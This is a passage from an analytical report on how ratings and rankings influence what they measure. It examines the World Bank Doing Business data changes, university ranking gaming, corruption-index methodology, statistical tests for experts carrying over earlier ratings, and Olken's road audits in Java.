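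Investors who saw the rank of 130 rated their likelihood of recommending investment about 1 point lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who saw no rank (p = 0.002). The rank of 30 raised the average by only 0.15 points over no rank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bad rank therefore had the larger effect, whereas in Chapkovski's experiment with Russian regions the good score seems to have had the larger effect. The investors may have already assumed that a country growing at 7 per cent had a respectable rank.

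The result is relevant to the linear model's assumption that having no rating is like having a rating of zero. These investors viewed an unranked country much like one in 30th place, so a government in 130th place would have gained about as much from disappearing from the ranking as from climbing a hundred places. But they were judging a hypothetical country from five facts at most, with no money at stake. Investors making real decisions know much more, so a single rank would probably influence them less.

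### How Bank staff changed the data for four countries

In June 2020 members of the World Bank's Doing Business team told their managers that someone had altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

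In the draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018*, China fell from 78th place to 85th because its score had improved less than those of similarly ranked countries. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking overlooked their reforms, and the Bank was negotiating with its members, including China, for more capital. In October 2017, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the report's team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out on political grounds. At her request, the team considered using only the better result of Beijing and Shanghai, the two cities that represented China, but the same rule would also have raised rival countries' ranks.

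Team leaders then looked for answers that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting other countries. They worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva. They changed three answers, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, which returned the country to 78th place.

One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans, and it was easy to defend because experts disagreed about the law's effect. Pressure is therefore likely to work best where a score depends on judgement, and questionnaires on corruption consist largely of questions that require it.

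Two years later, the draft list of most improved countries had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then in charge of the department, had the team recheck Jordan's data. When the data proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index measured, and Djankov had publicly predicted that the advice would improve the country's results. A related change to the United Arab Emirates' data did not affect its rank.

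Azerbaijan's score fell by almost two points. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local professionals who answered the questionnaires, which would have been a presentational response. An internal check confirmed most of the reforms, but the team left out three on his orders. Udayavani reports that the Bank's later corrections moved Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th and Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd.

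### What the accused replied and how far the problem went

Those accused contested much of this. Georgieva, who headed the International Monetary Fund by the time WilmerHale reported, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, as quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The Fund's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and found that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for a wish to improve it. Machen and colleagues found no proof that he had ordered a change. Djankov denied revising the 2018 report and said that he couldn't remember an email in which he approved the changes. He defended his decisions on Azerbaijan as correct.

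The dispute is mainly about who gave the orders. The evidence that staff changed data under pressure is stronger, because it comes from the people who did it. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) states that 9 of the 15 team members interviewed by internal auditors had felt pressure to manipulate data, and that 8 said they had done so. WilmerHale did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. The pressure came from inside the World Bank, whose leaders wanted something from the governments it rated.

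Auditors found that the World Bank's Doing Business team made 112 changes to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after the drafts had circulated within the Bank. Nine of these changes had no documented reason, and staff had already reported all nine. The Bank processed about 490,000 data points a year, so the proven manipulation was rare. But the Bank's review of irregularities examined only changes made between the draft and publication, so it would have missed any earlier ones.

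### The closure and Business Ready

The Bank released WilmerHale's findings on 16 September 2021, in its *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021), and ended the series. It had also asked a panel of economists to review the methodology in *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021). The panel urged the Bank to stop selling governments advice on improving their ranks, which it called "an apparent conflict of interest", according to Bloomberg (2021). The Gujarat auditors had a similar conflict because the polluting plants paid them. In Devex's *After World Bank scandal, what's the future of Doing Business*, panel member Justin Sandefur called the Bank's report "doomed to political interference". Paul Cadario, a former Bank official, thought there would have been less gaming without the ranking.

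The reviews led to two proposals for protecting the data. The Bank's management planned to recirculate any late changes at least two weeks before publication, so that more people could notice them. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final, so that nobody outside it would know which numbers to complain about. The second proposal fits the Chinese case better, because the pressure grew after the president's office had seen the draft ranks. A publisher could combine the two by circulating the data without the ranks, although recipients could then calculate most of the ranks themselves.

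Business Ready, the successor to Doing Business, scores three areas separately: regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice. The World Bank uses expert questionnaires for the first two and mainly surveys of firms for the third. Passing a law should therefore do less to raise the third score unless firms notice a difference. Experts still answer that score's questions on starting a company and on insolvency, because few firms go through either in a given year. A published manual sets out the procedures and safeguards for producing the data.

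The World Bank's Business Ready report covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024 and 101 in the latest, *Business Ready 2025*. The Bank planned a full edition for 2026. It publishes no single overall ranking, but governments have produced their own. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) quotes the head of the country's anti-red-tape agency, who welcomed 53rd place out of 101. MyJoyOnline reports that senior officials in Ghana met business leaders and Bank staff to discuss the country's weak results, such as 34 out of 100 for market competition. Such meetings can lead to real reform, changes in presentation or lobbying, as the committees around Doing Business did.

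### Law schools and Columbia University

Universities supply many of the figures that determine their own ranks, which gives them more ways to respond. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed well over a hundred administrators and professors at American law schools about the annual US News & World Report ranking. They described the results in the paper *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and a later book, *Engines of Anxiety*. The table sorts some of the practices they recorded.

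| What the ranking counted | What some schools did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance-test scores of new students | Moved scholarship money from students in need to applicants with high scores | Real, if better-qualified students are the goal |
| Entrance-test scores of new students | Put applicants with lower scores into part-time courses, which the ranking left out at the time | Presentational |
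| Share of graduates in work | Gave graduates temporary jobs around the date of the count | Mostly presentational |
| Reputation among academics and lawyers | Sent brochures to people likely to fill in the survey | Presentational |

Even the scholarships did little for law schools as a whole. The number of applicants with high scores hardly depends on the ranking, so schools mostly took these applicants from one another, and poorer students lost support. Careers staff also shifted effort to the measured task, tracing graduates for the statistics when they could have been advising students. The brochures were meant to influence the reputation survey. The next section examines how that survey depends on earlier rankings.

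Interviews are good for uncovering practices that a school would not put in its annual report. They are less reliable for estimating how common those practices are, since people may describe a rival's tricks more readily than their own.

In February 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published his doubts about the data behind the university's second place in the US News ranking of national universities. Columbia had reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used the public class directory to estimate that the figure was between 63 and 67 per cent. The university submitted no data to US News that summer. In September it gave a corrected figure of 57.1 per cent and said that it had relied on outdated or incorrect methods. US News then ranked it 18th.

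Most of Columbia's 16-place fall in 2022 probably came from the removal of errors that had raised its earlier rank, since nothing suggests that its teaching got much worse that year. The 16 places are only a rough measure of the errors' effect, because US News had to use assumed values for some of the missing data. The classification doesn't depend on whether anyone at Columbia meant to mislead. The data that US News saw made conditions at the university look better than they were, until someone with inside knowledge compared the data with another source.

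### Firms with poor environmental ratings

Most of these cases lack a measure of actual conditions separate from the rating. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel used one in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), which covers several hundred American companies. The ratings came from KLD, an agency that advised investors who wanted to avoid companies with poor social or environmental records. The outcome was toxic emissions, which the law requires many plants to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency whether or not their owners are rated. KLD had also greatly expanded its coverage, so Chatterji and Toffel could follow companies that were rated for the first time because of the agency's decision rather than their own.

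Companies with poor ratings later cut their emissions more than other companies did. The difference came mainly from companies that were in heavily regulated industries or had cheap ways to improve. This is good evidence of a real response, because a company that only wanted to look better could have written a glossy environmental report instead. In the linear model, b is negative here because a worse rating led to better conditions. The result also fits the experiment in Gujarat, where the worst polluters accounted for most of the improvement.

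Some of the reductions may not be real, because companies estimate many of their emissions themselves and a change in method can look like a reduction. Others may not have been caused by the ratings. High emissions were one of KLD's reasons for a poor rating, and a company that earned one in an unusually dirty year would probably have improved the next year anyway. This is less likely to account for the results at companies with cheap ways to improve, since chance alone wouldn't explain why they in particular made larger cuts.

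### Disputes over the Corruption Perceptions Index

A government that dislikes its CPI score cannot negotiate over the underlying data with Transparency International, which only averages ratings by other institutions. *The Janus Face of Valuation* (Ringel 2023) describes how the organisation defends itself by stressing that these sources are independent and reputable. Governments mostly dispute their scores in public instead. When Pakistan's score fell from 31 to 28 in the 2021 index, the information minister, Fawad Chaudhry, said the fall reflected ratings of the rule of law and not financial corruption. As described earlier, Ukraine's NACP reminds readers, even when the country's score has risen, that it measures perceptions.

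Transparency International makes the same point and defends its use of perceptions by arguing that people hide corruption. In *The corruption perception index and the political economy of governing*, Baumann examined the sources the index used from 2001 to 2016 and found that most were products for corporate clients or surveys of business elites. He notes that from 1997 to 2011 the organisation didn't mention the business bias it had acknowledged in 1995, but he doesn't accuse it of distorting the index on purpose.

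Transparency International also relies on outside experts to vouch for its methods. This made it vulnerable in 2009, when Johann Graf Lambsdorff, the economist who had run the Corruption Perceptions Index for years, withdrew and called for the index to be ended. Transparency International revised the method in 2012 and had independent statisticians check the new version. It has since warned readers not to compare scores from before and after the change. Ringel points out that the map on its website nevertheless let visitors click through every edition since 1995 without a break.

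These defences concern how the scores are compiled and don't address whether a government can influence the analysts and economists who supply them. Malaysia's task force studies what shapes perceptions of the country, which suggests that some governments intend to try, by reform or by presentation. Governments could also put pressure on the raters. Economists at the World Bank and the African Development Bank provide two of the CPI's sources, and they rate governments that are members and borrowers of their institutions. This conflict of interest is much like the one in the Doing Business case, but that investigation covered neither source, so it isn't evidence that pressure has changed their ratings.

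## Statistical tests of whether experts repeat earlier ratings

An analyst may keep her score close to last year's without knowing it, and without leaving emails that investigators could find. Researchers have therefore looked for carry-over in the ratings themselves, often by studying why different experts agree. Agreement alone does not show carry-over, because it can have several causes. Three risk agencies could all give a country a low score for corruption because their analysts saw the same bribery, read one another's ratings or the same published index, or share an impression that poor countries are corrupt.

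### How the Worldwide Governance Indicators use agreement

The answer matters most for the World Bank's WGI, which give more weight to sources that agree closely. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the statistical method, an unobserved-components model. The score that source k gives country c is

y(c,k) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c) + ε(c,k)].

Here g is the country's true level of governance, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across countries. The source's error, ε, has a variance of σ²(k), and α and β convert the true level into the source's own units. The estimate of g is a weighted average of the rescaled scores, with

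weight of source k = [1/σ²(k)] ÷ [1 + sum of 1/σ² over all sources]

standard error = 1 ÷ √[1 + sum of 1/σ² over all sources].

With four sources that each have an error variance of 1, every source gets a weight of 0.2 and the standard error is 0.45.

Nobody can observe g, so statisticians infer the error variances from the correlations between sources, assuming that different sources make independent errors. If the errors of the four sources instead have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, their scores will correlate at 0.75, where independent errors would have given 0.5. A statistician who assumes independence will then conclude that each error variance is only a third and report a standard error of 0.28, when the true figure is at least 0.62.

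*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the World Bank's revised method, keeps the assumption that errors are uncorrelated across sources, both within a year and between years. An agency that repeated only its own old mistakes would not violate this assumption, but several agencies that relied on the same published score would. The WGI exclude the CPI and other sources that openly build on other ratings, but analysts can still read them. The WGI also reuse a source's last value when it has no new edition, so some WGI scores persist for the same mechanical reason as Ukraine's CPI score.

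### A test for correlated errors

Kaufmann and Kraay reason that commercial risk agencies are more likely to share errors with one another than with the executives who answer business surveys. If so, the agencies' ratings should correlate more closely with one another than with the surveys. To test this, Kaufmann and Kraay compared ratings from four agencies (the Economist Intelligence Unit, the PRS Group, S&P Global and the security firm Crisis24) with the executive surveys of the World Economic Forum and IMD for every year since 2005.

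For five of the six governance indicators, the agencies' ratings correlated about as closely with the surveys as with each other. The correlations between agencies were flat or falling slightly, but they should have risen if analysts had kept adjusting their scores towards those of their competitors. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

This test could easily miss shared errors. Suppose two agencies each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.25, so that their scores correlate at 0.625. A more precise survey, with an independent error variance of 0.28, will also correlate at 0.625 with each agency, even though the agencies share part of their errors. If the survey were less precise than the agencies, independent agencies could seem to be copying each other. Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledge this second possibility and say they would count any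 excess agreement between agencies as a shared error.

The executives may not be independent either. If they and the analysts read the CPI, both correlations will rise and the difference between them will stay small. The flat trend is also weak evidence against carry-over. By 2005 the CPI had been published for ten years, so any convergence may already have happened. Analysts who give old scores the same weight every year would produce a flat trend anyway.

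Ordinary citizens make a better comparison group because few of them read risk reports. In *Growth and Governance*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006) report a correlation of 0.7 across 23 African countries between executives' views of government effectiveness and citizens' answers in Afrobarometer, a household survey. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.86. The result suggests that executives and citizens respond partly to the same conditions, but both groups also know whether their country is rich or poor, which could produce some of the agreement.

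### Estimates that allow for dependent errors

In *Measuring governance*, Tarverdi and Magnusson (2020) re-estimated the WGI, allowing errors to depend on one another within clusters of indicators. Their estimates differ significantly from the originals and can change the conclusions of two highly cited papers.

Kaufmann and Kraay tried the simpler change of giving every source the same weight. For 2023, the results correlate with the published indicators at 0.97 or more. Even so, 17 per cent of countries' scores for the rule of law and 24 per cent of those for political stability moved outside their original 90 per cent intervals. For each of the other four indicators, including control of corruption, the share was below 5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with the revised method and again found correlations of at least 0.97. When they left out one source at a time, the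 correlations never fell below 0.96.

These findings are compatible. A correlation of 0.97 across some 200 countries, from the best governed to the worst, still allows substantial changes among countries with similar scores, and those changes can affect an economist's conclusion. But no one can tell from the data alone which part of the agreement is error, so Tarverdi and Magnusson's estimates depend on which errors they allowed to be related. The equal weights don't solve this, because if every source scores a country 10 points too low, any weighted average of those scores will also be 10 points too low. For the same reason, stable results after reweighting or dropping a source are not evidence that experts judge independently.

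### Whether the type of rater matters

Hawken and Munck (2011), in *Does the Evaluator Make a Difference?*, criticise the makers of both indices for relying on correlations, which are unaffected by consistent differences in level. If an agency scored every country 15 points too low, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the correct ones. Hawken and Munck instead compare the average scores that different types of rater gave to the same countries in the same years, using 23 corruption indicators from 1996 to 2007.

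Commercial risk agencies were the strictest, followed by experts at non-governmental organisations and then business executives. Development banks and surveys of the public were the most lenient, with no detectable difference between them. The gap between commercial agencies and development banks was 14.7 per cent of the scale, while three development banks that rated the same countries with shared guidelines differed by only 1.5 to 3 per cent on average.

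The comparison probably overstates how much the rater matters, because the three banks also asked the same questions. A risk analyst thinking about foreign investors and a citizen thinking about the local clinic may each be right about a different kind of corruption. A uniform difference in strictness is also easy to remove. The α(k) term in the WGI model removes it, and Transparency International's rescaling has much the same effect.

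Regional differences are harder to correct. Compared with their ratings of the world as a whole, commercial agencies were harsh on Latin America, South East Asia and the post-Soviet countries, and generous to Western Europe and North America. Business executives were generous to the post-Soviet countries. If the agencies' harshness towards Latin America is a mistake, their errors are correlated, but a shared outlook or shared clients could explain that even if no agency looked at earlier ratings.

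### The dispute over economic growth

Growth could give raters a shared impression in this way. If an economy is booming, an analyst may assume that its government is competent. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued that this halo effect distorts the WGI. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Kurtz and Schrank compared countries' scores for government effectiveness with economic growth in the previous two years, controlling for income per head, education and population. Countries that had grown faster had better scores.

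In their 2006 reply, Kaufmann and colleagues extended the analysis to all six indicators and seven years between 1996 and 2005, running 42 regressions. Recent growth was associated with significantly better scores in 32 of them. They then used the logarithm of income, because its relationship with governance is closer to a straight line, and replaced the measure of education with school enrolment, which is available for about 150 countries rather than 100. After these changes, recent growth was associated with better scores in only 6 regressions and with worse scores in 7.

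This is a serious objection, since a real halo should not vanish after such ordinary changes. But Kaufmann and colleagues report the two changes together, so it is unclear whether the first result came from the wrong curve for income or from the choice of countries. Running the new equation on the original 100 countries would help settle this.

Their second argument is that good government may cause growth. A country that has been well governed for decades will tend to have grown quickly in the past two years, so recent growth and good scores will be correlated even if no analyst is biased. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the original equation for government effectiveness, recent growth stayed significant in only one of five years. Long-run growth also predicted a separate measure of civil service professionalism that Kurtz and Schrank themselves considered free of such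 bias.

The separate measure covers only 35 countries at a single date, but it supports the idea that some of the link with growth is real. A halo effect could also contribute, because a reputation earned over 20 years of growth can impress analysts too, and controlling for long-run growth would hide its effect.

Finally, Kaufmann and colleagues calculate that even if Kurtz and Schrank were right, the halo would account for only 1.6 to 5.6 per cent of the variance in scores between countries. Even a share this small can matter for comparisons over time. If the figures are ratios of variances, growth one standard deviation above average would raise a score by 0.13 to 0.24 standard deviations. The upper figure is close to the 0.27 points on the WGI scale that Öhler and colleagues attributed to the American aid programme, so a boom in a few candidate countries could be mistaken for a response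 to the incentive.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, rejected 11 criticisms from four papers as conceptually wrong or without empirical support. More regressions of the same kind are unlikely to settle the dispute, because governance and growth affect each other. A better test would use growth unrelated to the quality of government. For example, a jump in the world price of copper raises incomes in countries that export it without making their officials more capable. If those countries' scores for government effectiveness rose within a few months, a halo effect would be the likely reason.

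### Reputation surveys of universities

University rankings allow a more direct test, because researchers can see both the published rank and the experts' next ratings. US News & World Report asks university leaders to rate other institutions and counts their answers towards its next ranking. In a 2010 paper on American colleges, Nicholas Bowman and Michael Bastedo found that the published rank predicted later reputation scores even after they controlled for earlier reputation and for measures of the colleges' quality.

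Bowman and Bastedo (2011) analysed the first three years of the world university ranking published by the Times Higher Education Supplement. A university's place in the first ranking predicted how its reputation score changed afterwards, but its place in the second did not predict the change in the third year. They interpret this as anchoring, in which people's judgements stay close to the first number they see.

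The null result for the second year counts against the idea that experts copy the latest rank every year. It also makes the first result more convincing, because if the first ranking had predicted reputation only by reflecting some unmeasured aspect of quality, the second should have predicted it too. Still, the study covers only one ranking over three years, and the effect of an established index such as the CPI could be much smaller.

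Whether an answer that follows the rank is an error also depends on what the survey is supposed to measure. It is an error if q is the quality of teaching and research, but if q is reputation itself, a rank that makes a university more admired has changed q, and a survey that records the change is correct.

### False carry-over

Controlling for quality, as in the 2010 paper, may not solve the problem, because the controls measure quality imperfectly. If two universities are equally good and the one with the higher earlier rank gets the better rating, the rank must have had some influence. But even a modest error in the controls can create the appearance of carry-over where none exists.

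Suppose experts judge a country's corruption perfectly every year and ignore their old ratings, so that r = q. Conditions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next. A researcher who doesn't know how good the experts are has an independent measure of corruption, m, with an error variance of 0.5. She regresses this year's rating on m and last year's rating, expecting the second coefficient to be zero if there is no carry-over. It is

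0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9² + 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.65.

A researcher would conclude that experts rely heavily on their old ratings, although the true effect of those ratings is zero. The coefficient on m is only 0.28, so the experts would also seem to pay little attention to actual conditions.

Last year's rating has a coefficient of 0.65 because m is a noisy measure of this year's conditions. Last year's rating measured last year's conditions exactly, and conditions change slowly, so it contains information about this year that m lacks. Replacing it with next year's rating would give the same coefficient, even though next year's rating can't influence this year's.

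| Error variance of the independent measure | Its correlation with actual conditions | Coefficient on last year's rating (true effect zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Even a measure that correlates at 0.95 with actual conditions, far better than one can expect for corruption, produces a false carry-over effect of 0.31. Real carry-over gives a similar result. If experts gave their previous rating a weight of 0.5 and ratings had no effect on conditions, the regression with an error variance of 0.5 would give a coefficient of about 0.82. A large coefficient on last year's rating is therefore poor evidence of carry-over unless the researcher knows how accurate the other measure is.

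She could use a second, independent measure as an instrument for the first, keeping only the variation in the first that the second predicts. Random errors in the first measure then drop out, and in this example the coefficient on last year's rating falls to zero. This works only if the errors in the two measures are independent, which is the assumption that caused the trouble with the WGI.

### When records can reveal the effect of a published prediction

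*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies a related problem in machine learning. Its example is again a bank that predicts default from facts such as income. The predictions affect interest rates, which in turn affect the risk of default. The bank wants to know what would have happened if it had made a different prediction about the same person.

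Ordinary records can't show whether a prediction influenced the outcome if the bank always makes the same prediction from the same facts. Suppose the prediction is always 2x, where x summarises the facts, and the outcome is always 3x. The facts may have produced all of the outcome, or they may have produced x and the prediction the other 2x. Both explanations fit every record perfectly, however many the bank collects.

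Randomness in the predictions solves the problem because similar people then receive different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention one possible source, the noise an organisation adds to protect privacy. Cut-offs between risk classes can help in the same way as the rounding of CPI scores, because people with almost the same facts receive different predictions if they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Without further assumptions, comparing these people shows the effect only near the cut-off.

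A difference in shape can also reveal the prediction's effect. If the facts and the prediction each affect the outcome linearly, but the bank calculates the prediction from the facts with a nonlinear formula, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. This method depends on knowing that the facts' direct effect is linear, and nobody knows whether that is true for corruption.

In all these cases, someone must have recorded the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that a prediction doesn't change the facts it came from and that it affects only the person it concerns. Country ratings can violate both assumptions. A government that passes an anti-corruption law for show changes the evidence behind its rating, and an investor who leaves one country may move to a neighbouring one.

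### Designs that would separate carry-over from real effects

An organisation that publishes ratings could create the missing randomness by adding a small random amount to each score and announcing that it does so. In the earlier example of such an experiment, each added point raised the next rating by 0.6 points. This effect includes both carry-over and the real response.

To separate them, the organisation could hide last year's score from a randomly chosen half of each country's experts. Both halves would rate the same country in the same year, so actual conditions couldn't explain a difference between their ratings. For example, the old score might be 40 and current conditions 58, with the experts who didn't see the old score averaging 58 and those who did averaging 49. Seeing the score would then have moved the average 9 of the 18 points back towards 40, so w is 0.5. Combining this with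 the result of the other experiment gives the real response, b = (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

This design doesn't require a separate measure of corruption, but it does require countries whose conditions have changed since the last rating. If the old score is still right, both groups will give the same answer whatever the value of w. The experiment would also underestimate carry-over if it used experts who have followed a country for years, because they will remember its score. Newly recruited experts would be less likely to know the score.

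An organisation that doesn't want to add noise could release the new scores for a random half of countries in January and the rest in July, and collect fresh ratings of all of them in between. Differences between the two halves that appear within weeks would mostly reflect carry-over or quick changes in presentation, because bribery seldom changes that fast. The comparison would end in July, when the remaining scores came out, so it could provide little evidence about real responses that take years.

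## Comparisons of expert ratings with audits, experience surveys and other records

In Gujarat, technicians could check the auditors' reports by measuring the smoke. Corruption is harder to measure, but researchers have used proxies such as the thickness of a road, the bribes households admit to paying and the number of bids for a contract. One of the most careful studies is Olken's (2009) *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, which compares villagers' beliefs about corruption in a road project in rural Java with the money missing from the project.

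### Digging up roads in Java

The roads were part of a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. In each of 477 villages, a committee received a fixed sum, typically about 8,800 dollars, to build a short road of rock, sand and gravel. The committee bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had paid.

Engineers later dug ten holes at random places in every road and measured the materials in them. Surveyors collected prices in neighbouring villages and asked workers about their wages. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had cost. His measure, *missing expenditures*, is the logarithm of the reported cost minus the logarithm of the estimated cost. It averaged 0.24, so a typical committee reported spending about 27 per cent more than the estimate. Some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, so his team also built four test roads to measure normal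 losses.

Interviewers asked 3,691 adults how likely corruption was in their village's road project. About 64 per cent answered "none" and 9 per cent refused to answer. Many of those who refused seemed uncomfortable saying there was corruption, so Olken counted them with the villagers who suspected some, which brought that group to 36 per cent.

Villagers were only slightly more likely to suspect corruption where more money was missing. A 10 per cent rise in missing expenditures, from 0.24 to 0.264, was associated with a 0.8 per cent rise in the probability that a villager believed there was any corruption, from 36 to about 36.3 per cent. At that rate, the probability would be only 3 percentage points higher in a village with the average amount missing than in one with nothing missing.

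The little that villagers knew was specific to the road. The estimate stayed about the same when Olken controlled for how corrupt each person thought the village head, the village parliament and higher officials were.

Ten holes are a small sample of a road, and poor measurement can make a strong relationship look weak. Olken therefore split the holes and price quotations for each road into two halves and used one half as an instrument for the other, as in the earlier example with two measures of corruption. The estimated effect rose only from 0.109 to 0.128, so random sampling error explains little of the weakness, although the test can't detect errors that affect both halves.

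### Why officials inflated quantities

A committee member who wants to steal 100 dollars can report either too high a price for sand or too many truckloads of it. Villagers know roughly what a truckload costs, but even an engineer can't tell how many truckloads went into a road without digging it up. Accordingly, villagers' suspicion rose about three times as steeply with inflated prices as with inflated quantities, and the effect of inflated quantities was too small to distinguish from zero.

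The officials seem to have understood what villagers could see. On average, reported quantities were about 27 per cent too high, while reported prices were about 1 per cent below the surveyors' prices. Committees may have received bulk discounts that the surveyors could not get, so some of the reported prices may have been inflated. But the discounts would have had to be very large for inflated prices to matter as much as inflated quantities.

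Nobody had published a rating of these villages, but the officials' behaviour resembles a presentational response, because they kept the evidence that villagers could check looking clean. An index of corruption based on the prices in official accounts would have shown almost none. Raters may therefore know little partly because the rated party has chosen what to hide from them.

The villages also took part in a randomised experiment. Olken told some of them in advance that government auditors would definitely check the project, and missing expenditures fell by 0.3 standard deviations. The audits mainly reduced the inflation of quantities, which villagers couldn't see, and perceived corruption fell by only 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations. In other villages, people received anonymous comment forms and invitations to meetings about the project, and perceived corruption rose by 0.10 to 0.16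 standard deviations, although missing expenditures hardly changed. A researcher who had only the perception data would probably have missed the success of the audits and might have concluded that the comment forms made corruption worse.

### Whether suspicion reduces corruption

More ethnically diverse villages had higher perceived corruption but less missing money. Olken measured diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, which ranged from 0 to 0.51. Perceived corruption was 0.65 to 1 standard deviation higher in a village at 0.51 than in a village at 0, and missing expenditures were 0.73 standard deviations lower.

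He suggests that people in mixed villages trust each other less and suspect more corruption, so they watch the project more closely and give officials fewer chances to steal. Suspicion would then reduce the corruption that people suspect, just as a low score can shame a government into reform.

The data support several steps of this explanation. In the more mixed villages, 36 per cent of residents trusted their fellow villagers, against 52 per cent elsewhere, and attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money was 22 per cent higher. Within a single village, people who thought the president of Indonesia was likely to be corrupt had 83 per cent higher odds of attending a meeting about the road. Differences between roads can't explain this, because people in the same village lived near the same road. Diversity did not have the same benefit in an Indonesian rice programme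 that Olken had studied earlier, and he suggests that this is because the programme had no such meetings.

The last step, from attendance to less theft, is the weakest. In the experiment, handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings had almost no effect on missing expenditures. This doesn't refute the explanation, because people who come out of suspicion may ask harder questions than people who come because they were invited. But only about 9 per cent of the villages, or roughly 43, had a diversity above 0.05, and they may have differed from the others in ways that Olken didn't measure. The explanation is plausible but unproven. A better test would be to raise suspicion in randomly chosen villages, for example by telling residents how much money goes missing in an average project, and then dig up the roads to measure missing expenditures.

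Olken ran a small test of whether people answer differently when they expect publication. Interviewers told a random subset of 630 villagers that someone would read a summary of the answers aloud at a village meeting. Their average answers did not differ significantly from those of the other villagers. Experts may react differently, because a risk analyst has to defend her score to clients, while a villager's answer is anonymous and reported only as part of a summary.

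### What experts believe and what households report

Digging up roads is expensive and can't measure bribery at a clinic or a police checkpoint, but surveys that ask people about their own experience can. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006), in *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?* (Can we trust international databases on corruption?), used such surveys of more than 35,000 people in the capitals of eight African countries. They also gave 350 experts a "mirror survey", which asked them to estimate how the people surveyed would answer. Both groups were asked about the same everyday bribery, so the comparison is fairer than one between a household survey and a general corruption score.

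The experts consistently overestimated bribery, and their ranking of the eight countries did not correlate with the ranking from households' answers. Their estimates were least accurate in the countries with the worst international scores. The experts also overestimated how much the population tolerated corruption, and their errors partly followed their own political preferences.

If households concealed bribes, the experts' overestimate would look larger than it was. Concealment could distort the ranking only if people were more secretive in some countries than in others. With only eight countries, even a correlation of 0.7 would fall just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, so the experts may have known somewhat more than the result suggests.

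The experts' answers agreed closely with the published indices. The experts may have known the published scores and relied on them, or they may have shared an impression of Africa with the people who produce the indices. According to innovations-report's summary of the research, *Reliability of corruption indicators in relation to development aid*, the results can't show which explanation is correct.

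Razafindrakoto and Roubaud report a direct example of carry-over, in which experts at the Economist Intelligence Unit refined their judgements in light of the CPI, which in turn used the Unit's ratings. If so, part of the CPI's earlier scores returned to it through one of its sources. The claim is about practice twenty years ago and doesn't include how much weight the experts gave the index, so it can't provide a value for w.

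### What shapes perceptions when experience is the same

Eight African capitals may be unusually hard for outside experts to rate. *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?* (Donchev and Ujhelyi, 2013) makes a wider comparison, using the United Nations' International Crime Victims Survey. Interviewers asked people whether an official had demanded or expected a bribe from them in the past year. In the 2000 round, the share who said yes ranged from 0.1 per cent in the United Kingdom to 36 per cent in Uganda.

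Countries with more bribery generally had worse WGI scores for control of corruption, but the relationship nearly disappeared when Donchev and Ujhelyi controlled for income per head, religion, political institutions and other national characteristics. At the same level of reported bribery, experts and executives perceived less corruption in countries that were richer, were more Protestant or had a longer history of democracy. For example, Latvia and Ukraine had almost the same level of reported bribery, but Ukraine's perceived corruption was almost one standard deviation higher. In their model, Latvia's higher income, larger Protestant population and lower dependence on natural resource exports account for most of that gap.

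This looks like a halo effect, but measurement error can produce the same pattern, as it did with false carry-over in the previous section. With the error variance of 0.5 used there and a correlation of 0.7 between income and actual conditions, income would have a coefficient of about 0.35 even if experts judged corruption perfectly and ignored income. Donchev and Ujhelyi obtained similar results with a survey in which executives estimated how much firms like theirs paid in bribes. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one survey, but measurement error could still explain it if both surveys miss the same things.

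A weak link between experience and perception can also arise among perfectly rational people. Someone who starts with a belief about her country and learns from her own dealings with officials should give her experience a weight of

V ÷ (V + S),

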